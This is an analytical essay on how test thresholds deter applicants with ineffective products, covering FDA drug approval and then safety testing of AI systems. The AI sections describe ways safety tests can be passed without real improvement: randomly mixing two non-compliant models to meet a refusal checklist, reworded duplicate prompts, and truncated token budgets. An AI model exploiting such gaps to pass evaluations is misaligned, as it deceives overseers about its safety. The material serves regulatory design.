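|---|---|---|---|---|
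| 6% test, at least 100 patients | 950 | 94% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% test, at least 300 patients | 815 | 94% | 300 | 17% |
| Level set by each trial's own cost | 730 | 97% | 2,150 | 80% |

All three rules keep out the owners of bad drugs. Under the third, the owner of the weaker drug spends $47 million on a trial judged at the 47% significance level. The public gains little from each such approval, since the drug helps only one more patient in 100 than the existing treatment.

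A regulator might do better still by being stricter about some trial designs to steer companies towards others. Tetenov rules this out only in a limited case, where applicants may be unsure of their product's quality, approval is worth the same to all of them, and they choose between two trials. The more expensive trial is more precise, and both cost less than half of what approval is worth. Under these conditions, no other rule does at least as well with every applicant and better with some. Tetenov still leaves the general question open in a later lecture.

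### Several claims from one trial

A company that tests one drug in ten groups of patients has ten chances of a lucky result. FDA guidance from 2022 asks companies to correct for this by making each test stricter. Viviano and colleagues consider the usual reason for such corrections inadequate, because a higher chance of making at least one mistake across many decisions doesn't imply that each decision should be stricter. They instead examine how the extra claims affect the company's incentives.

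Suppose a company makes J claims, each worth R if it passes, and the regulator tests each one at size α. If every claim is false, the company expects to earn at most αJR. Submitting them is unprofitable if α is below

C(J) / (JR),

where C(J) is the cost of research on J claims. How strict each test must be therefore depends on how fast the cost grows with the number of claims. There are two limiting cases, which a company with claims worth $200 million each can illustrate:

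- **All costs are fixed.** The company pays $10 million for a trial, and further claims cost nothing. For one claim the right level is 10/200, or 5%. If the regulator tested ten claims at 5% each, ten false ones would earn $100 million on average. The right level for each is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. Dividing the level by the number of tests in this way is known as the Bonferroni correction.
- **Costs grow in proportion to the claims.** Each claim needs its own $10 million trial. Ten false claims tested at 5% still earn $100 million on average, but the trials now cost $100 million too. The right level is 100/2,000, or 5%, so no correction is necessary.

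In the second case, the chance of at least one false approval is 40% if all ten claims are false and the trials are independent. Many standard corrections limit this chance, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. But a company that earns money from each approval cares about the average number of approvals, and it pays in full for every attempt.

The family-wise error rate matters if only the first success has value. Viviano and colleagues suggest this may be true of a company that needs one approval to stay solvent, or a researcher who needs one significant result to publish. With a single prize of $200 million and a $10 million trial, the chance that any of ten false claims passes must be at most 5% to deter the applicant. If the tests are independent, this requires a significance level of 0.51% for each.

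The total value of the claims matters more than their number. If ten patient groups share a $200 million market equally, each claim is worth $20 million. Ten false claims tested at 5% then earn $10 million on average, the same as a single false claim for the whole market. In this case, deterring the applicant requires no correction for the number of claims, even though the cost is fixed.

A company with one good drug might also add bad ones to its trial, especially if they cost nothing to include. The Bonferroni correction discourages this. If the company adds nine useless drugs, each drug is tested at 0.5% instead of 5%, which cuts an effective drug's chance of approval from 80% to 46%. Expected revenue from the good drug falls by about $68 million, and the nine useless drugs bring in only $9 million.

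Some applications that mix good and harmful drugs will still be profitable, and the regulator has to be sure that they do no harm on average. Suppose a company tests two drugs at the 5% level, which is just strict enough to deter it from testing two useless ones. One drug has a true effect one standard error below zero, so it passes 0.4% of the time. The company breaks even only if the two chances of approval add up to 10%, so the other drug must pass 9.6% of the time, which requires a benefit of 0.34 standard errors. That benefit is only about a third the size of the first drug's harm, but the good drug passes more than 20 times as often, so the public gains on average. Viviano and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of claims with normally distributed errors of equal size. Their proof assumes that the drugs don't interact and that a claim worth twice as much to the company also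 matters twice as much to the public. Without the second assumption, a very profitable good drug with few users could pay for an application that included a harmful drug with many.

### What additional claims cost in practice

Real research costs fall between the two limits. For drug trials, Viviano and colleagues use published averages for the last stage before approval, in which fixed costs make up 46% of the total. They assume that the average trial covers three groups of patients. If 5% is the right level for one claim, the level for each of J claims is then

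5% × (1 + 2.56/J) / 3.56.

Their second set of estimates comes from funding proposals that researchers submitted between 2009 and 2021 to the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), which supports randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes. Across about 600 to 700 proposals, depending on the calculation, doubling the number of treatments raised the total budget by only 10% to 17%. The resulting levels for each claim, taking the lowest of these estimates for J-PAL, are:

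| Number of claims | Bonferroni correction | Drug trials | J-PAL studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

For drug trials, the Bonferroni correction is much too strict when there are many claims. The right significance level never falls below 1.4%, because each additional group of patients costs money. For J-PAL studies, the correction is nearly right.

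The J-PAL figures differ between rich and poorer countries. In rich countries, the number of treatments had almost no effect on the budget once Viviano and colleagues took staff costs into account, which would justify the full Bonferroni correction. They suggest that researchers there can often use existing administrative records, while those in poorer countries have to pay for new surveys. However, the rich-country estimate is based on only 85 proposals. The estimates also compare different projects, whereas a regulator needs to know what it would cost a given applicant to add one more claim.

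Whether to correct across separate studies depends on whether they share costs. If the regulator based the significance level only on the number of claims in each study, companies could run one trial and report it as several, as though they had paid the fixed cost each time. Viviano and colleagues note that this would be easier to detect when a company tests one drug in several populations than when it tests several drugs in one population, because a single drug has the same chemical formula in every report.

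### Spending instead of evidence

A regulator could keep loosening the test in exchange for larger trials until it approved the drug regardless of the data. In the example with a $4 million fixed cost, a trial with 4,800 patients costs $100 million, as much as approval is worth, so the deterrence condition allows a size of 100%.

Tetenov describes a case in which a regulator could approve every good product and no bad ones, which no test on noisy data can achieve. Every applicant knows its product's quality, and better products earn more. The regulator approves anyone who has spent exactly what a product with zero benefit would earn, and rejects everyone else.

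If all approved products earn the same, approval still has to depend on the data, if only slightly. Suppose approval is worth $100 million. The regulator could use a test with a size of 99% and require applicants to spend $99 million. A drug one standard error below zero passes this test 91% of the time, so its owner loses about $8 million on average. The owner of a clearly effective drug is almost certain to pass and makes about $1 million.

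This method fails when companies are unsure about their products. Suppose approval is worth $50 million for a harmful drug, $100 million for a useless one and $150 million for an effective one. The harmful drug's effect is 2.49 standard errors below zero, and the effective drug's is 2.49 above. Suppose also that the regulator requires companies to spend $100 million and ignores the data. A company that sees a 60% chance that its drug is effective and a 40% chance that it is harmful expects approval to be worth $110 million, so it applies. The regulator approves the drug, and 40% of such approvals are of harmful drugs. A company that sees a 40% chance of an effective drug and a 60% chance of a harmful one expects approval to be worth only $90 million, so it does not apply.

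An ordinary $10 million trial with a 10% test does better in both cases. Each company would apply, and the test would approve the effective version 89% of the time and the harmful one almost never. Spending can reveal only what the applicant already believes, while a trial also produces information the applicant lacks.

The method also fails if the owners of good products can't pay, because the rule then selects for wealth as well as quality. A small company may be able to raise $10 million for a trial but not $100 million. It could try to borrow the rest, but lenders, like the regulator, don't know the drug's quality, and the regulator no longer requires a trial that might have informed them.

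An application fee is a milder version of the same idea. A $20 million fee on top of a $10 million trial raises the cost-to-reward ratio in a $100 million market from 10% to 30%. With perfectly informed applicants, the regulator could then raise the test's error rate to 30% without attracting any bad drugs. A drug with a benefit of one standard error would pass 68% of the time instead of 39%, and its owner's expected profit would rise from $29 million to $38 million. A drug with a benefit of 2.49 standard errors already had a high chance of passing, so its owner's expected profit would fall from $79 million to $68 million.

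Relaxing the test in return for a fee can do harm when applicants are unsure whether their drugs work. A company that thinks its drug has a 90% chance of being useless would apply under either a 10% test without the fee or a 30% test with it. Useless drugs would make up 50% of approvals to such companies in the first case and 73% in the second. If the regulator charged the fee and kept the 10% test, this company would not apply. Only companies that put the chance of a useless drug at about 75% or less would apply, and at most 25% of approvals would be for useless drugs.

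The regulator could reduce the burden on good products by refunding the fee when a product is approved. In a $1 billion market with a 5% test, a refundable deposit of about $42 million deters the owners of useless drugs about as well as a nonrefundable fee of $40 million. The owner of a drug that passes 80% of the time would lose the deposit one time in five, so the deposit would cost about $8 million on average. The owner would still have to raise the full $42 million before the trial began.

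## Drug approval: do actual thresholds deter ineffective drugs?

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has usually needed two successful Phase III trials, the large final studies before approval. Each had to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. Half of that 5% covers results favouring the comparison treatment, so an ineffective drug passes one trial 2.5% of the time and both trials 0.0625% of the time, or once in 1,600 attempts.

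The FDA can also accept less. Bates and colleagues reduce its practice to three standards, and assume that a company intent on bluffing could complete the necessary trials for $50 million. Dividing this cost by an ineffective drug's chance of approval gives the profit at which a bluff breaks even:

| Standard | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Profit at which a bluff breaks even |
|---|---|---|
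| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial, significant at the two-sided 1% level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, of which either succeeds | 4.9% | $1 billion |

Bates and colleagues consider profits of $1 billion to $10 billion typical, so the two-trial standard deters owners of ineffective drugs in all but the most profitable markets. Under the loosest standard, a company with an ineffective drug and a $10 billion market would make $444 million on average. The FDA rarely applies a standard that loose, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. By contrast, every drug approved on a single trial from 2012 to 2016 had a trial p-value below 0.005, except for drugs for cancer and rare diseases.

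### Estimates of the cost-to-reward ratio

Tetenov gets 15% for the average drug by dividing the average cost of a Phase III trial, $119.2 million, by the $802 million that companies spent on research and development for each approved drug. He uses R&D spending in place of profit because a study of sales data had found the two to be about equal on average. Drugs in the top tenth sell 5.5 times as much as the average drug, which lowers the ratio to 2.7% if their trials cost the same.

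*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* uses public cost and revenue data by drug class. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost is $141 million and the median revenue is $3.56 billion, so the cost is 4% of revenue. Each trial patient adds about $130,000 to the cost, so a trial with 300 patients would raise this to 5%. Cancer drugs have a median fixed cost of $648 million, and the critical threshold for one that earns $5 billion is between 10% and 20%.

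Shi and colleagues assume a cost of $200 million and cap the average profit from an ineffective drug at $800 million, which gives the highest ratio of all.

| Estimate | Cost | Reward | Cost-to-reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetenov, average drug | $119 million | $802 million | 15% |
| Tetenov, top tenth of drugs | $119 million | $4.4 billion | 2.7% |
| Bates and colleagues | $50 million | $1 billion to $100 billion | 5% to 0.05% |
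| *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, heart drugs | $141 million plus patients | $3.56 billion | About 5% |
| *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, cancer drugs | $648 million plus patients | $5 billion | 10% to 20% |
| Shi and colleagues, ineffective drug | $200 million | $800 million | 25% |

Nearly all of these ratios are far above 0.0625%. If the two-trial standard were meant only to deter ineffective drugs, it would be much stricter than necessary for most drugs. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* concludes that a 5% threshold is about right for a drug with median revenue, but its model has only one trial. The FDA usually required two, so this result is not evidence that the two-trial standard was well matched to costs and rewards.

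### Which costs and rewards should count?

The fixed costs in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* include research and development, but a company with an abandoned drug has already paid for most of that. If it needed only a $50 million trial for a chance at $5 billion, its ratio of cost to potential payoff would be 1% instead of 10% to 20%.

The cost of a trial is also uncertain. KEI, an advocacy group that works on drug prices, reproduces figures from a confidential industry sample in which Phase III testing cost $255 million on average, with a median of $200 million. Bates and colleagues cite another estimate with a median of $20 million per trial. They chose a low figure because a bluffing company would run a cheap trial. If the trial cost $20 million, Tetenov's ratio for the average drug would fall from 15% to 2.5%, without adjusting for inflation between the two sources.

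The reward matters just as much. Bates and colleagues assume that an ineffective drug would earn as much as an effective one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* describes this as unlikely for the best-selling drugs, because doctors and later studies would generally expose a drug that did not work. If an ineffective drug earned at most $800 million, even a $50 million trial would cost 6% of the reward, and all three standards would deter its owner.

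A dispute over cancer drugs turned on the same questions. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor, argued with colleagues that companies could profit from testing inert compounds. They put the cost of a Phase III trial at $22 million and assumed that one trial in 20 would succeed by chance, so each success would cost $440 million. Cancer drugs had a median revenue of $1.67 billion about four years after approval. The Cancer Letter, in *Reviews of Prasad’s “thought experiment”*, published assessments by three anonymous reviewers, who disputed every part of the calculation:

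- **Chance of success.** Half of all false positives favour the comparison treatment, so a company would need 40 trials for each success.
- **Cost.** The estimate left out earlier trials. Including them raised the cost to about $39 million per drug.
- **Reward.** Revenue is not profit. With a profit margin of 30%, $1.67 billion in revenue becomes $500 million.

With these corrections, one reviewer calculated that a success would cost $1.56 billion and earn $500 million. Prasad and a co-author, Christopher McCabe, replied that they had deliberately assumed a one-sided 5% test, and that the FDA had sometimes accepted even weaker evidence. They said companies often test an existing drug against many cancers, so the early costs are sunk. They noted that sales continue long after the fourth year, and estimated total revenue at $5.4 billion.

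The reviewers were right that revenue overstates the reward, but a 30% margin may understate it, because reported profit normally excludes money spent on research. With $22 million trials and a 2.5% chance of success, testing an ineffective drug is profitable on average if approval brings in more than about $880 million before trial costs. That is about half of the four-year revenue but only a sixth of the $5.4 billion. The reply is weaker, however, if the early costs are sunk because the drug is already on the market, since a further approval then brings in only the extra sales for the new cancer.

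### Companies that are unsure about their drugs

In the example from Shi and colleagues, a company that knows its drug is ineffective has no reason to apply under any of the three standards. Even a 5% chance of $800 million is worth only $40 million, far less than the $200 million cost. Yet their limits on the share of approvals that are bad can be very high, because an effective drug may earn much more:

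| Standard | Effective drug earns $1 billion | Effective drug earns $25 billion | $25 billion, highly cautious company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.25% | 7% | 4% |
| One trial at the 1% level | 2% | 39% | 23% |
| Two trials, of which either succeeds | 20% | 89% | 78% |

These are worst cases, not estimates of how many approved drugs fail to work. They are high for lucrative drugs because a company will apply even if it has very little confidence that its drug works. If an effective drug would earn $50 billion and was certain to pass, a company indifferent to risk would pay for trials under the loosest standard even if it thought the drug had only one chance in 300 of working. Risk aversion deters companies less than it might because Shi and colleagues assume that each has $5 billion, so the trials put only 4% of its wealth at risk. Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA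 might relax its standard for less lucrative drugs.

### Thresholds chosen by disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, instead use Bayesian decision analysis to choose the threshold that minimizes the combined expected harm from wrong approvals and wrong rejections. In the version they published with Isakov in 2019, the recommended thresholds range from about 1% to 30%, depending on the type of drug. A severe disease justifies a looser test because patients lose more when the regulator rejects a drug that works.

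Bates and colleagues object that this analysis does not account for how companies would respond to looser thresholds. If a trial costs $50 million and an ineffective drug has a 30% chance of passing, the test deters the drug's owner only if approval is worth $167 million or less. If approval is worth $1 billion, the owner would make an average profit of $250 million by running the trial. The treatments for which the analysis favours the loosest tests may also be among the most profitable, since patients and insurers will pay a lot for them.

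A defender of the analysis could reply that some bad applications are worth accepting when a disease is severe. Suppose that approving an effective drug does ten times as much good as approving an ineffective one does harm, and that effective drugs have a benefit of 2.49 standard errors. In the $1 billion market, a threshold just under 5% deters owners of ineffective drugs from applying and approves 80% of effective drugs. A 30% threshold approves 98% of effective drugs, but every owner of an ineffective drug applies. The 30% threshold is still better if there are fewer than about six potential ineffective drugs for each effective one, but the stricter threshold is better if there are 20, as in the example from Bates and colleagues.

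### Must a Bayesian trial control the false approval rate?

In January 2026 the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on trials whose main conclusion rests on a posterior probability. According to Berry Consultants' *Guide to the draft FDA Bayesian guidance 2026*, the usual rule in such trials is to declare success if the probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum is above a set level.

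The FDA does not always require companies to calibrate this level to a Type I error rate, but calibration is the first approach in its draft guidance. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) calls that discouraging at first glance, because mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning can cause confusion. Cytel's *FDA’s Bayesian Guidance* explains that a company and the FDA can agree not to calibrate, an option that often comes up for childhood and rare diseases. The company can then justify its criterion by the posterior probability itself or by weighing benefits against risks, but must still specify the criterion in advance. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, also stresses that companies must justify their priors and work out beforehand how the design will perform.

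Calibration can make a large difference. Suppose an earlier trial of the same size estimated a drug's benefit at two standard errors, and the regulator uses that result as its prior. If success requires a 97.5% posterior probability that the drug works, the new trial needs to show a benefit of only 0.77 standard errors. An ineffective drug would do so 22% of the time. To lower this rate to 2.5%, the regulator would have to raise the required probability to 99.7%. The new trial would then need to show a benefit of 1.96 standard errors, the same as without the earlier trial.

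Whether the uncalibrated rule still deters applications for ineffective drugs depends on who paid for the earlier evidence. If the company ran both trials on this drug, then before the first one an ineffective drug had at most a 2.5% chance of approval, and the company had to risk the cost of at least one trial. If the prior comes from something the company did not pay for, such as research on a similar drug, the 22% chance applies, so the trial would have to cost at least 22% of the reward to deter a company that knows its drug is ineffective.

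### From two trials to one

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced a larger change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The agency would by default require one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. Prasad is the doctor who had warned about inert cancer drugs, and Makary was the FDA's commissioner. The agency may still ask for a second trial, for example if a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has a flaw.

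Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the law has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, so this is a change of policy. Makary told STAT that the change would take effect once the FDA had updated its guidance, and that updating its policies could take three to six months. Cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already, so the change mainly affects drugs for common diseases, according to AJMC.

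Prasad and Makary acknowledge that a second trial cuts an inert drug's chance of success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They put the cost of a single trial at $30 million to $150 million. Under the old rule, a bluffing company could wait for the first trial to succeed before paying for the second, so it would expect to spend only 2.5% more than the cost of one trial. If the confirmatory evidence stops no ineffective drugs, a bluff breaks even at these profits:

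| Requirement | $30 million per trial | $150 million per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, one after the other | $49 billion | $246 billion |
| One trial | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |

The profit needed to make it worthwhile to seek approval for a drug known to be ineffective is about 41 times lower under the new rule, and now falls within the range that Bates and colleagues consider typical. But if ineffective drugs earn no more than $800 million, one trial still deters their owners, even at the lowest cost.

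The change matters more for companies that are unsure. Suppose the $200 million in Shi and colleagues' example pays for two trials, and a single trial would cost $100 million. The limit on the share of approvals that are bad would rise from 0.25% to 22% for drugs that earn $1 billion if they work, and from 7% to 89% for those that earn $25 billion.

The confirmatory evidence could make up for some of this. With a $50 million trial and a $10 billion market, the chance of approving an ineffective drug must be below 0.5% to deter the company. A single trial, which an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, is enough if the other evidence rules out at least four in five ineffective drugs. But much of that evidence may exist before the trial starts. A company whose ineffective drug looked good in the laboratory already knows that it has the other evidence it needs, so its chance of approval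 is still 2.5%. The extra evidence then reduces the number of companies that could seek approval for a drug they know is ineffective, but does not deter the rest.

Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial makes sense if companies test inert substances and have no other way to check them, but that modern drug development is no longer like that. This may be true, but tests of inert substances could also be rare because the two-trial rule deterred companies from running them.

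Makary also told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. That is correct, but deterrence depends on the test's false positive rate, which enrolling more patients does not reduce.

A single trial could match the old standard's pass rates for both effective and ineffective drugs. Suppose an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing each of two trials, so a 64% chance of passing both. If the company put all the patients into one trial, the FDA could require a result 3.23 standard errors above zero, which an ineffective drug would reach 0.0625% of the time. The effective drug would pass 77% of the time, so the company could enrol 18% fewer patients than in the two trials combined and keep the drug's chance at 64%. This reduction is much smaller than the reduction from dropping one trial, and a second trial also guards against flaws in how the first was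 run.

### Do companies respond to approval standards?

There is little direct evidence that companies submit more ineffective drugs when standards fall. Carpenter and Ting's comparison of large and small companies suggests that companies are strategic about when to submit, but it does not show what happens when the standard changes. Most of the estimates above are calculations of what a profit-seeking company ought to do, not observations of what companies have done.

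In their reply to the reviewers, Prasad and McCabe cite figures showing that companies take weak cancer drugs into Phase III. Of the Phase III trials that failed, 18% followed a negative Phase II trial, 31% followed only inconclusive ones and 6% had no Phase II trial before them. The companies may have been gambling on a lucky result, or they may have believed in their drugs despite the earlier evidence. The figures cover only failed trials, so they do not show how common such decisions were among all Phase III trials.

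Regulators and investors expect companies to respond to the new policy. Prasad and Makary predict a surge in drug development. According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought it could improve drugs' chances of approval and lower the cost of late-stage development. Neither forecast indicates how many of the additional drugs will work. Some will be good drugs for which two trials were too expensive.

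The policy change could provide better evidence. If the FDA continues to judge each trial at the same 2.5% level, the same mix of drugs in trials of the same size should succeed about as often as before. Researchers could compare the success rate of first Phase III trials before and after the change, using cancer and rare-disease drugs as a control group because the change affects them less. If the success rate fell only for common diseases, that would suggest that companies had begun testing weaker candidates. Researchers still could not tell whether these drugs were ineffective or had small benefits, because drugs with small benefits also fail often. They would need follow-up studies of the drugs that won approval.

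## What it would take to deter a developer from submitting an unsafe AI system

In the model's terms, an AI developer is the applicant, a set of safety tests is the trial, and approval means rejecting the hypothesis that the system is unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests cost $1 million and the release would earn the developer $1 billion. The cost-to-reward ratio is 0.1%, so the tests deter the developer only if an unsafe system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If that chance were 5%, submitting an unsafe system would cost $1 million and return $50 million on average.

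Suppose the regulator calls a system unsafe if it fails at least once in 1,000 uses on average, and approves it only if it completes n independent trials without failing. A system at the limit passes with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.1% at n = 6,905. If the release is worth ten times as much, deterring the developer takes only about 2,300 more trials.

This rule often rejects safe systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses, a tenth of the limit, gets through 6,905 trials without a failure only half the time. If the regulator allowed up to two failures in about 11,230 trials, the test's size would still be 0.1%, but this system would pass 90% of the time.

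The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 6,905 trials consisted of about 690 prompts, each in ten similar wordings that always gave the same result. A system at the limit would then pass half the time, and its owner could expect $500 million from a $1 million test.

### What the tests cost

As with drug trials, costlier testing loosens the condition. For a $1 billion release and a rule that allows no failures, the fewest trials that deter the owner of an unsafe system are:

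| Cost per trial | Trials needed | Total cost | Size | Chance of approval for a system that fails once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.84 | 10,820 | $20,000 | 0.002% | 34% |
| $145 | 6,905 | $1 million | 0.1% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 5,248 | $5.2 million | 0.5% | 59% |
| $10,000 | 3,385 | $34 million | 3.4% | 71% |

The price in the first row comes from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which reports that one leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks by AI agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks. It also reports that the cost of running a single benchmark on that leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude.

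Tests for dangerous abilities tend to be expensive because agents need time to show what they can do. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised their budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a 50-million-token attempt would cost $250, and the roughly 6,430 attempts needed for deterrence would cost about $1.6 million. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also suggests that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

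Lowering the token budget saves a regulator money, but it may make a test less precise and also bias it toward passing unsafe systems. AISI reports that modest limits on computing lead tests to underestimate what models can do. If a system is unsafe because of what it can do with a large budget, a test that stops it early could pass it far more often than the test's stated size allows.

Only spending that the application itself requires counts towards C. If a developer would run the same tests anyway, their cost doesn't discourage it from applying. According to the talk, any given capability quickly becomes cheaper to use. If testing gets cheaper too, the required tests will deter less each year unless the regulator makes them stricter.

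For very rare failures, the cost of testing can provide nearly all of the deterrence. Suppose the regulator tolerates only one failure in a million uses and each trial costs $145. About 1.5 million trials, at a total cost of $220 million, would deter a developer that knew its system was unsafe. But a system with a failure rate right at the limit would pass 22% of the time, so the test gives little protection against developers who mistakenly believe their systems are safe.

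### Penalties for failing

The regulator could also charge developers a penalty F if their system fails. The owner of an unsafe system then expects to make αR − (1 − α)F − C. This is a loss if

α < (C + F) / (R + F).

Suppose a test costs the developer $1 million, release is worth $1 billion, and an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing. A penalty of about $52 million for failing is then enough to deter the developer from submitting an unsafe system. A refundable deposit on a drug application works out the same way, except that the applicant has to raise the deposit in advance. A developer doesn't have to raise the penalty in advance, but it may be unable to pay after failing.

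If a safe system has an 80% chance of passing, the penalty costs its developer about $10 million on average, which is small compared with a release worth $1 billion. But a developer whose release is worth only $10 million would lose about $3 million on average by submitting the same safe system, so it would not submit. This developer's cost-to-reward ratio is 10%, so the 5% test would deter it from submitting an unsafe system even if there were no penalty. The penalty therefore has to depend on what the release is worth.

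A penalty of $52 million, like a test of size C/R, does little to discourage developers who are unsure whether their system is safe. If a developer thinks its system has a 90% chance of being unsafe, and a safe system would pass 80% of the time, the system's overall chance of passing is 12.5%. Deterring the developer would take a penalty of about $142 million.

### Liability after release

Liability reduces the reward for getting an unsafe system approved. If the developer of such a system expects to pay damages of L after release, its expected profit from applying is α(R − L) − C. As long as L is less than R, the deterrence condition becomes

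α < C / (R − L).

If L is at least R, an unsafe system isn't worth releasing, so no test is necessary. Below that level, liability adds little deterrence. Expected damages of $500 million raise the maximum permitted test size only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a 5% test deters the developer only if expected damages are above $980 million. That is 19 times the penalty for failing that would have the same effect, because an unsafe system fails a 5% test 19 times as often as it passes. If the regulator uses both liability and a penalty, the developer is deterred if α < (C + F) / (R − L + F).

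Liability has the advantage of costing the developers of safe systems nothing, provided courts can tell which systems caused harm. If victims can prove their case only one time in four, then for the developer to expect to pay $980 million, damages have to be about $3.9 billion, which many developers could not pay. Chen et al. conclude that the possibility of extreme, large-scale harm makes full liability impractical for AI products, and that regulation limiting this risk can work better.

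How well liability deters a developer also depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. If it puts the risk of harm at a tenth of the true level, it will treat expected damages of $980 million as $98 million, and a 5% chance of approval will seem worth about $45 million. The 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, shows that taxes on expected or actual harm generally fail because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, which can't observe their beliefs and so can't set the right tax. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users, and then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system.

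An earlier version, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), was more favourable to liability. It found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even when developers could pay only limited damages.

Liability can also discourage useful releases. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) recommend ruling out liability for activities with large benefits to others and using it where those benefits are small.

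Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who obtain certification from a private body should receive protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Certification would be voluntary, so the reward for passing would be this protection rather than market access. Developers whose models are easiest to misuse would gain the most from it, so the usual assumption that better products earn at least as much from approval as worse ones would no longer hold. If protection saved such a developer $500 million and certification cost $1 million, the certifier would need a test with a size below 0.2% to deter it from submitting an unsafe model.

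### Which requirements can incentives enforce?

So far, the regulator's only requirement has been a limit on how often a system fails. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which other requirements a regulator could enforce in this way. They use the kind of licence menu that Bates and colleagues proposed, in which the test results determine how much a provider may earn. The entry fee is C, and no licence is worth more than R.

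The regulator sees only how the system behaves, so it defines compliance by the system's evidence distribution, meaning the probability of each possible test result. The menu has two goals:

- **Exclude non-compliant providers.** None of them can expect to earn more than C from any licence.
- **Keep compliant providers.** Each of them can find a licence that earns more than C on average.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can achieve both goals if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so, for example, a system exactly at a limit on failures counts as non-compliant. Convex means any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

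Convexity is necessary because any menu that excludes two non-compliant models also excludes every mixture of them. If the menu excludes both models, each would earn at most C on average from any licence. A provider that answers each request with one of the two, chosen at random, would earn a weighted average of these amounts, which is also at most C. If that mixture is compliant, the menu excludes a compliant provider.

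For the converse, suppose the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Then, for any compliant distribution, the regulator can score test results so that this distribution has a higher average score than every non-compliant one. The regulator can rescale these scores into a licence that pays, on average, at most C to non-compliant providers and more than C to the compliant provider.

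A limit on the average failure rate meets the condition, because any mixture of two models that each fail at least once in 1,000 uses also fails at least that often.

### Mixtures and checklists

A checklist usually doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a regulator requires systems to refuse more than 75% of dangerous biology requests and more than 75% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses 99% of the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse. Neither model complies, but a provider that sends each request to A or B at random refuses 79.5% of both kinds, which meets both requirements. Any licence that makes this mixture profitable also makes at least one of the two models profitable.

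Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as a way around the rules because the provider has not improved either model. But users of the mixture still get a system that refuses 79.5% of both kinds of request. If that isn't safe enough, the 75% standard is too low, because it would also accept a single model with the same refusal rates.

A cautious regulator could treat all mixtures of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. If the test contains equal numbers of the two kinds of request, the regulator would have to require an average refusal rate above 87.5%. Models A and B and all their mixtures would then fail, but so would a system that refuses 85% of both kinds, which comfortably meets the original standard. Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the requirement with one that avoids this problem, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups instead of accuracy for the worst-served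 group.

The theorem is less restrictive when a licence can depend on a long series of results. The proof assumes that a mixture earns a weighted average of what its component models would earn. This holds if the licence depends on a single result, but not if the regulator tests each requirement separately and approves only systems that pass both tests. If each test has a size of 0.1%, a non-compliant system has at most a 0.1% chance of approval, because it falls short on at least one requirement. With 3,000 requests of each kind, models A and B would almost never pass both tests, while the mixture would pass more than 99% of the time. The regulator would still discourage systems that barely meet both requirements, because they would be too unlikely to pass both tests.

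### Experiments with licences

The first of Singh and colleagues' three experiments simulated a test with three possible results. The regulator prohibited three distributions, each of which gave two results a probability of 35% and the other 30%. A provider that switched among the three distributions at random produced each result a third of the time. This provider received a valuable licence when the regulator compared it with each prohibited distribution separately, but not when the regulator also prohibited all mixtures of them, so in that case it had no reason to enter.

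The second experiment concerned spurious features, which are patterns that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. The researchers used Waterbirds, a standard set of images of land birds and water birds against different backgrounds. About 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. One provider trained a classifier in the ordinary way, and another used a method that aims for good accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst.

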